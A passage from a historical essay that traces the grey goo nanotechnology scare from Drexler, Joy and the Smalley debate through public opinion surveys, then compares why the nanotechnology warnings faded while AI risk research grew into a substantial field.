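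Drexler estimated the copying time from the arm's speed and the machine's size. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could swing about fifty million times faster, so a million steps a second seemed a modest target, and some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second. He put the machine at under 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion, to be safe:

1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

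Bacteria take about as long in good conditions. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones after ten hours and a visible speck after a century. But every copy also makes copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 68.7 billion. Drexler wrote that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. His figures are easy to check. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, which gives these times:

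| Combined mass | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tonne | about 65 | 18 hours |
| The Earth | about 138 | 38 hours |
| The Sun | about 156 | 43 hours |

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out food and energy. Drexler noted that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before this happened. Bacteria double about as fast and have existed for more than three billion years, yet they don't outweigh the Earth. The passage also belongs to the hopeful part of the book, where fast copying is the reason assemblers could make goods cheaply. A few pages later, Drexler describes a rocket engine that grows in a vat in less than a day and weighs over 90 percent less than a metal one.

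In a later chapter, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warned of artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He explained that masses of such machines need not be grey or gooey, and that the name "grey goo" was meant to suggest that something able to wipe out all life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. His main remedy was an "active shield", a worldwide defence of tiny machines that would work like an immune system. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare.

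Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later worked out some of the limits that simple doubling ignores. In a 2000 study archived by the Foresight Institute, he proposed the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. Machines that digest living matter give off heat. Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and that faster ones would run hotter and so be detected sooner. Twenty months would give people time to respond, unlike the two days that simple doubling suggests.

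### Bill Joy's second reading

Ball recalls in the essay *Techno-pipe dreams* that by the end of the 1990s, nanotechnology had become the technology people expected to bring either utopia or ruin, while AI seemed to be getting nowhere. He likens the grey goo of those years to superintelligent AI today. The warning that reached the widest audience came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in *Wired* magazine in April 2000.

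In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes reading *Engines of Creation* twice. In the mid-1980s it gave him "a sense of calm", because if the abundance it described was on its way, he didn't need to solve so many problems himself. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist he trusted told him that single-molecule electronic components had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. The same book frightened him once he had changed his mind about how soon the technology would arrive.

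Joy also worried about genetic engineering and robotics, because all three technologies could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, one self-copying machine can become many. He also thought that small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He expected assemblers "within the next 20 years". He rejected Drexler's shield because it might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He saw "relinquishment", or giving up certain kinds of research, as the only realistic alternative. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies that companies wanted to sell.

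The weak point in Joy's argument is the step from molecular electronics to assemblers. A switch made from one molecule doesn't build anything, let alone a copy of itself, so the news that changed his mind was little evidence for grey goo. The twenty years he gave have passed without an assembler. Some critics at the time accepted the danger but objected to his remedy of giving up research. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response.

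### A novel and a prince

Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, used the idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, infect people and fight humanity for survival. University of Toronto Magazine traces the story to Drexler's scenario. Much of the horror of Drexler's goo comes from how dull and mindless it is, but Crichton made his swarms able to learn, which suits a thriller because it gives the characters an enemy.

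The alarm in Britain peaked in spring 2003. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, had published a critical report on nanotechnology, and Time's *Little Worries* says the group's research prompted Prince Charles to take up the subject. On 27 April *Scotland on Sunday* reported that he feared science could "kill life on earth", and two days later the *Guardian* explained why he feared a "grey goo nightmare". Spiked's *Nanotechnology* (2003), which lists these headlines, complained that scientists were now wasting their time on mythical risks. A Times Higher Education editorial that week, *'Grey-goo' scare stories don't merit new regime* (2003), said the prince was wrong to predict that humanity would end as goo and suggested he had paid more attention to *Prey* than to science.

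Charles denied having predicted anything of the kind. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, published in July 2004, he wrote that he had never used the expression and that self-copying robots belonged in science fiction. A denial fourteen months after the event doesn't prove what he thought in 2003, but the worries he set out in the article were quite different. He pointed out that only an estimated 5 percent of the European Union's nanotechnology funding went to environmental, social and ethical questions. He asked who would own the technology, whether it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and who would be liable if it caused harm.

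Charles's article also quoted John Carroll, a retired Cambridge engineer, who said that unless people took care, it would be surprising if nanotechnology brought no upsets like thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Charles endorsed the remark. The newspaper ran a news story beside the article, Lean's *Prince warns against new 'thalidomide' disaster* (2004). Its headline was closer to what Charles had written than the goo headlines were, but it again reduced his questions about regulation to one frightening image.

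### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley argued that the machines themselves were impossible. In the subheading of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, the reply to how soon people will see Drexler's robots is "the simple answer is never". He argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a machine that puts one atom in place must also control its neighbours, which would take a separate arm for each. The working space is only about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across, and the fingers on these arms would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because the atom being moved would often cling to them. Finney (2001), who posted long excerpts from the article to a mailing list, said it contained nothing new for people who knew Smalley's earlier criticisms.

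In an open letter in the spring of 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and ordinary chemistry would then bond them. Enzymes and ribosomes already make precise products without fingers, so they can't be necessary.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he argued that their need for water would limit Drexler's assembler. An assembler that used enzymes would need a supply of them, a way to replace damaged ones and a liquid interior, and it could only make things that survive in water. Living things make wood, flesh and bone, but they can't make silicon crystals or steel. An assembler that worked without water would depend on chemistry that nobody had discovered, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

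Drexler chose neither option. He described a small factory, without enzymes, living cells or swarms of robots, in which conveyors carry molecular parts and computers control their positions. Molecules in a liquid collide at random and may react in the wrong place, but a machine can hold them apart until they are correctly lined up. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book.

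In the last letter, Smalley compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. Two molecules forced together will usually react, he wrote, but seldom the way the builder wants, because many atoms have to move in a particular sequence. An enzyme surrounds the molecules and guides them through that sequence, which a simple arm can't do. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

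Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had refuted a design that nobody was defending. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was much harder to answer, and Drexler answered it with theory because he had no working device. Neither man established his main claim. Even if only a few reactions are reliable, they might be enough to build useful machines, so Smalley's objection doesn't show that such machines are impossible. Drexler's calculations about an unbuilt factory don't show that anyone can build it. Twelve years later, Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found no generally accepted proof or refutation. Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, was less neutral, announcing in *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story* (2003) that Smalley had failed to defend national policy.

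### The American research programme

National policy mattered because a great deal of money had become available. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, in January 2000. A separate law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, authorised about $3.7 billion for such research over four years. President Bush signed it on 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine's cover date. The programme was almost four years old by then, though writers sometimes confuse it with the law.

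Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" for atom-by-atom construction. The initiative used it for nearly any work with matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, including new coatings and carbon nanotubes, which Smalley studied. Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for such a programme and, according to Baum, believed that talk of the dangers threatened public support for it. Drexler's open letter quotes Smalley as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the initiative should go forward.

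The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that lawmakers who praised the industrial potential of nanotechnology were thinking of Drexler's machines rather than products such as stain-free trousers, while industry representatives dismissed his ideas as fantasies. The House of Representatives had asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final Act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up by themselves, as the parts of some viruses do in a test tube.

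The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, carried out the study and still gave Drexler's proposal four pages in a 2006 report. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific error in his calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what such factories would achieve. It found the ideas hard to judge because they fell outside both normal science, which looks for new knowledge, and normal engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments that could test them. By 2015, academics still paid the subject little explicit attention, though related work, such as folding DNA into useful shapes, was thriving.

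Drexler blamed grey goo for much of this. He said researchers denied that his machines were possible because they wanted to keep their own work clear of the scare. Smalley was influential, and his remarks show that he did worry about the scare. But funding agencies also had reason to hesitate, because no experiment had yet demonstrated the key steps. The fear of bad publicity probably made scientists more hostile than the technical evidence justified, but even without it Drexler would have struggled to win grants for a factory he couldn't yet begin to build.

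### An "obsolete distraction"

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who worked on the risks of molecular manufacturing, published a paper arguing that a nanofactory needs no free-roaming, self-copying machines. The press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) presented this as an admission, but added that the laws of physics still allowed runaway replicators. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He argued that factories without self-copying robots would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building anything like goo.

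This argument covers accidents better than malice, since someone who wanted to destroy the world would have a reason to do the work. Drexler thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology in a competitive world, including the weapons they might build. Some newspapers made his position sound contradictory. According to Drexler, the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that he now saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that he saw a far more serious danger.

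Eric Drexler didn't regret raising the risks of nanotechnology in 1986. He had described a worst case because he feared that readers excited about cures for cancer would ignore the downsides, but he hadn't expected it to dominate the technology's public image. He did regret the name "gray goo", and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had described desktop factories sooner, because a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet is less frightening.

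The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report the next month, on 29 July 2004. They had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that Drexler's machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream science or industry in developing them. Open Philanthropy points out that only two pages of the report dealt with the idea, and that those pages relied on the letters between Drexler and Smalley, the new paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. The two institutions were more concerned about nanoparticles, which companies were already making. The Royal Society's summary of the report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), calls for immediate research into the particles' effects on health and the environment and for rules to limit people's exposure.

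### Whether the public was frightened

Smalley's evidence that Drexler had scared children came from a school visit near Houston. Hundreds of pupils wrote essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and Smalley read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. But the pupils who wrote the best essays had probably read more about nanotechnology than their classmates, so their views are a poor guide even to those of other local children.

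National surveys found very little fear. For *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*, Cobb and Macoubrie (2004) surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone. More than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Forty percent expected more benefits than risks, 38 percent expected about as much of each, and 22 percent expected more risks. Respondents were more hopeful than worried. When asked to pick the most important danger to avoid from a list, they most often chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Fewer chose runaway robots.

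Multimedia Research's review *Nanotechnology and the Public* shows that several academic papers analyse these same 1,536 interviews, so they don't count as separate confirmation. The result also appealed to Drexler's supporters. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) praised Americans for clearly understanding the benefits and downsides, though most of the people interviewed had heard almost nothing about nanotechnology.

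The Royal Society commissioned a British poll of 1,005 people, which took place early in 2004, about nine months after the headlines about Prince Charles. Only 29 percent said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 percent could offer any sort of definition. Of those who could, 68 percent thought it would improve life and 4 percent thought it would make life worse. That 4 percent amounts to about eight people:

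0.19 × 1,005 ≈ 191, and 0.04 × 191 ≈ 8

Even after the goo headlines, then, most Britons did not recognise the word "nanotechnology", let alone fear the technology. Some people may have remembered a story about tiny robots without knowing the technical term, and a poll that asks about "nanotechnology" would miss them. The following year Macoubrie studied how Americans reacted after learning more about the technology. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), they welcomed its promised medical uses and worried about the lack of research into long-term effects on health and the environment. These concerns were much closer to the Royal Society's than to Crichton's.

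Because few people knew much about nanotechnology, fear could still have spread as they learned more. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with about 1,850 Americans. Some received only a brief definition, while others also read a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks. The researchers compared people who favoured free markets and traditional authority with people who favoured equality and collective action. Among those who received only the definition, about 61 percent of each group thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who also read the account, an estimated 86 percent of the first group and 23 percent of the second thought so.

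Information therefore didn't frighten or reassure people in general. They seem to have judged an unfamiliar technology by what they already felt about industry and regulation. The effect was larger than any in the AI experiments, probably because most participants had no earlier opinion of nanotechnology, but it might have faded as quickly as those did.

A later national survey, on using nanotechnology in medicine and to enhance people's bodies, found smaller effects. NC State University reported that when people learned about risks as well as benefits, support rose among those who had already heard of nanotechnology and fell slightly among those who had not. Michael Cobb, who ran both this survey and the 2004 one, concluded that researchers and companies should not be afraid to discuss the risks openly. Neither survey tested a vivid story about the end of the world, so Smalley could still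 have been right that grey goo in particular would do harm, although most of the public he was trying to calm had never heard of it.

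## Why the nanotechnology and AI warnings had different outcomes

After he left MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, where he looked for older fields that had once resembled the small field of AI risk research. Open Philanthropy expected to use the lessons in its own AI grants. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he explains that he chose cases partly for that resemblance and partly because he could find useful histories of them. Two of the fields, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, had grown very slowly. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

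Muehlhauser noticed three shared features that might have stunted nanotechnology and cryonics. Their early advocates wrote for a broad public before doing much technical work. This annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money. The advocates also disparaged those scientists, although they were the people best placed to join them. The scientists then worked to keep the advocates out. Cryonics is the more extreme case. According to a cryonicist's history, specialists in the biology of freezing changed their professional societies' bylaws to block cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

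Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether any of this had much effect. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. He studied nanotechnology much less thoroughly than some other cases, and he mistook the law of 2003 for the start of the American research programme. Some of his information came from early advocates of nanotechnology, who had reason to blame their critics. The nanotechnology story also supported his existing preference, formed at MIRI in 2013, for technical work over publicity.

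### Popular writing before technical work

The history of AI risk up to 2013 fits the first part of Muehlhauser's pattern well. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had spent years on essays, public talks and a Harry Potter story, and had published little that an AI researcher could use. That April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It expected Oxford and Cambridge to do the outreach better because of their prestige. It also thought a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's beliefs about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

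But technical work does not necessarily persuade researchers in neighbouring fields. Drexler published *Nanosystems* in 1992, six years after his popular book and eleven years before his published exchange with Smalley, and chemists remained unconvinced. MIRI had a similar problem. In MIRI's *conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2014), Steinhardt says he doesn't know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory, one of MIRI's main interests, is relevant, because he doubts that it is.

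*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Dario Amodei, did more to connect the two sides. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries into a technical agenda. The five problems in the 2016 paper include reward hacking, harmful side effects, and how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. Researchers could study all five in existing systems, whether or not they believed in superintelligence. *Nanosystems* gave chemists no comparable problems to study, because the factory it described did not exist.

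MIRI's retreat from publicity was also only partial. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reports that talking about superintelligence at networking events had achieved almost nothing. But when he asked new donors and researchers how they had become involved, they most often named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story as their starting point. MIRI had given schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the story's first 17 chapters. Muehlhauser also planned to help promote *Superintelligence*, which he classed as outreach to researchers because it was a scholarly monograph. The book became a bestseller and the field's biggest popular success up to that point, just after the field's main advocates had cut back on general outreach.

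Another case in Muehlhauser's study counts against the idea that popular writing should always come second. When a colleague asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal welfare movement what had first influenced them, more than half mentioned Peter Singer's popular book *Animal Liberation*. But a campaign can grow by winning supporters from any background, while a proposal in chemistry eventually needs chemists. AI risk needed both political support and researchers, which may be why popular writing helped it in some ways and hurt it in others.

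### Disparagement and exclusion

In the AI debate, too, both sides showed some disdain. In October 2013 Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI because he, Amodei and Steinhardt often criticised its strategy among themselves. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that a reasonable level of concern would be "way, way beyond" anything he saw in existing AI projects. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics regarded the alignment community with the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

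After 2014, however, many of the best-known warnings came from AI researchers or from people who tried to include them. Russell was criticising his own profession, and the open letter of January 2015 called for research without mentioning extinction. Even so, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) still referred in its subtitle to a "battle on the legitimacy of the debate". But no opponent of the AI warnings ever had Smalley's prestige and influence over public funding.

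Some of the harshest recent criticism of AI safety comes from a neighbouring field, the study of AI's effects on society. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a classification of how the two groups treat each other, which runs from "radical confrontation" through avoidance and separate coexistence to attempts at "critical bridging". A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly keep to their own field. AI safety has still grown quickly, so hostility from a neighbouring field is not enough to stop a young field from growing.

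Exclusion probably did more harm to Drexler because his critics had the chemists, laboratories and public grants needed to build an assembler, and he had little influence over any of these. People worried about AI could do a lot without a university's approval. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how they built their own community through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer adds that companies such as DeepMind gave some of them time and money for alignment research in the early 2010s.

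This independence had a drawback. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on the same study of the community, warns that a close-knit group relying on trust and reputation may come to think alike, and notes that this group has an outsized influence on policy. Chemists' gatekeeping may have been unfair to Drexler, but a field that cannot yet test its main claims benefits from some outside resistance.

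In this respect AI risk looks more like bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. From the 1960s, philosophers and theologians took up ethical questions that the American medical profession had largely neglected. Many doctors resented them, but courts and government commissions wanted answers, and the bioethicists had some ready. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent required one in ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser thinks $10–20 million from foundations and other early funders probably played a major part. Outsiders can therefore succeed even if professionals resent them, at least when the professionals have left an important question unanswered.

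### AI arrived and assemblers did not

The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress towards Drexler's machines had been slow mainly because the science was hard, and not because anyone had organised to cut off the money. Drexler's own figures show how little had changed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he imagines molecular parts one nanometre apart moving through a factory at ten centimetres a second:

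0.1 metres per second ÷ 0.000000001 metres = 100 million reactions per second

He then divides by 100 to allow for the larger machinery and other limits, which leaves a million operations a second. At that speed a factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, the same copying time he had given for an assembler in 1986. The figure was still a calculation 29 years after he first gave it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still described the technology as a future one and accidental grey goo as extremely unlikely.

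The best single explanation of why the AI warnings lasted is that AI became much more capable over the same years. Hinton and Bengio's public warnings of 2023 followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their support was partly a result of this progress rather than a separate reason the warnings lasted. Progress explains the first years less well. Russell's article with Hawking, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million all came more than seven years before ChatGPT, when people were responding to an argument and to early signs of progress, much as Joy had responded to news about molecular electronics.

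The two warnings also depended on scientists in different ways. Nobody would build assemblers if chemists ignored Drexler, so neither the danger nor the benefits would arise. AI researchers who ignored Bostrom kept building AI. Because companies were paying for that work, people worried about AI had to raise money only for making it safe, whereas Drexler's supporters also needed someone to pay for the machines.

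Muehlhauser's comparison is slightly lopsided because the nanotechnology field that he asks about, which stayed small, wanted to build a new technology, while the AI field he had in mind wanted to prevent one from causing harm. Nanotechnology in the broader sense did very well, with about $40 billion in US public investment by 2023 (Roco, 2023, *NNI at 20 years*). The fading of the grey goo alarm is not necessarily a failure either, because people were right to stop worrying if accidental goo was never likely.

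### One funder, two dangers

Nanotechnology risk and AI risk had much in common for a while, including some of the same people. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, had chapters on nanotechnology by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder and on AI by Yudkowsky. The organisations were also similar in size. Drexler's old institute, Foresight, took in about $814,000 in 2013, and MIRI's annual budget was about $1 million in 2015.

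On 23 January 2015, eight days after Musk announced his gift to AI safety, Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, then an academic visitor at Oxford, about nanotechnology. The interviewers were Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy on science. Two months later, Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority, while its work on nanotechnology remained what it called a "shallow investigation". Ridicule is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same funder considered both dangers within a few months and its staff were willing to take Drexler seriously.

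A better explanation is that AI safety had an obvious use for money. Drexler told interviewers that nanotechnology had no technical safety agenda like the one for AI. He worried about misuse rather than accidents, and his main safeguard was to build factories that could produce only a narrow range of goods. He thought getting everyone to build them that way was mostly a problem for institutions. Open Philanthropy also couldn't tell whether faster progress in nanotechnology would be good or bad.

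Cost alone wouldn't have ruled out funding nanotechnology research. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, and Open Philanthropy has since granted more than that for work on advanced AI. Large funders helped AI risk research grow, but they chose it partly because there were already researchers with problems to work on.

Drexler later turned to AI himself. In January 2019 he spoke at a workshop on beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), described AI systems as products of research and development, which consists of many separate tasks. He argued that as AI automates more of these tasks, technology improves faster, and the result could be a wide range of AI services without any single machine that has goals of its own. His Oxford report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticises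 earlier studies for treating superintelligence as one rational mind pursuing a goal. Drexler had revised his nanotechnology warning in a similar way in 2004, when he replaced free-roaming assemblers with an organised factory.

Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He was assessing his own work, but much of today's AI does reach people as a service. The model has come to fit less well as companies have put more effort into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

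### Recruits inside the companies

Smalley's career shows that a popular book can bring in a recruit who then opposes its author. The disagreement in AI was less hostile. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei questioned Yudkowsky's view that safety had to shape a system's design from the start. He expected someone, probably Google, to build a powerful vision system within 10 or 20 years, and he doubted that an AI containing it would necessarily be dangerous. He later wrote the *Concrete Problems* paper and founded Anthropic.

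Yudkowsky had told the same meeting that MIRI wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves, rather than people who would mainly influence someone else's project. Many later recruits went to work for the companies, where they had access to the most advanced models and some say in how those models were tested. Drexler's followers never had comparable access or influence in mainstream nanotechnology.

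By joining AI companies, safety researchers also gave their employers some control over what they could say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people chose. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Joining the companies helped the field of AI safety grow, but that growth is a poor measure of whether the field has made AI safer.

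### Different lessons from the same history

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, drew a different lesson from nanotechnology. In The Conversation in October 2023, they argued that nanotechnology had done better than AI by involving the public and outside experts. People who don't understand how a technology works may still understand very well how it will affect their jobs or their town. In the early 2000s, campaigners objected to claims that nanotechnology was safe, and extremists bombed researchers. Government agencies, companies, scientists and activists then worked together on risks to health and the environment, and agreed on common standards. By contrast, Maynard and Dudley wrote, the White House was consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

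Maynard had helped to lead this work on nanotechnology's risks, so he was partly assessing his own success. He and Dudley may also give public involvement too much credit. Most Britons and Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology in 2004, which made a public backlash unlikely anyway. The partnerships mainly dealt with materials already on sale, whose risks scientists could study with familiar methods. Their example is more useful for deciding who should have a say over AI in schools or hospitals than for working out how to control a superintelligence.

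In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) treated the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a warning about division. They contrasted it with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists met to agree on standards for genetic engineering, and with experts' united opposition to missile defences, which helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They advised people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI to support the same policies where they could, even if their reasons differed. The two groups still argue, and AI risk has gained political attention anyway, though it might have gained more without the arguments.

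A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) regretted that people had worried about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which parts were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," the campaigner said. According to Open Philanthropy, some scholars of responsible innovation see the nanotechnology dispute as a warning against focusing on the distant future at all, which is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom's readers concluded.

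The same history can support so much conflicting advice because nanotechnology and AI differ in many ways at once. AI arrived, while the nanotechnology described in the warnings did not. The AI warnings also gained the support of leading scientists, money for safety research and jobs inside companies, which the nanotechnology warnings lacked. Each of these developments made the others more likely, and two cases aren't enough to tell how much each one mattered. *From Nano to Quantum*, which looks for lessons in the ethics of nanotechnology, quotes a similar caution from Arie Rip and Harro van Lente that there is no "context and history independent way" to assess a new technology.

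An early popular campaign doesn't always stunt a field. AI risk began with popular writing and irritated many of the specialists it needed, yet it became a substantial research field. But these two cases can't show that AI risk would have grown more slowly without the books, or that better manners would have saved molecular nanotechnology. To test Muehlhauser's suggestion properly, historians would need to study many more fields that began with popular writing. They would have to record how neighbouring scientists reacted before anyone knew whether the technology would work, because almost any early publicity looks wise once a technology has succeeded.
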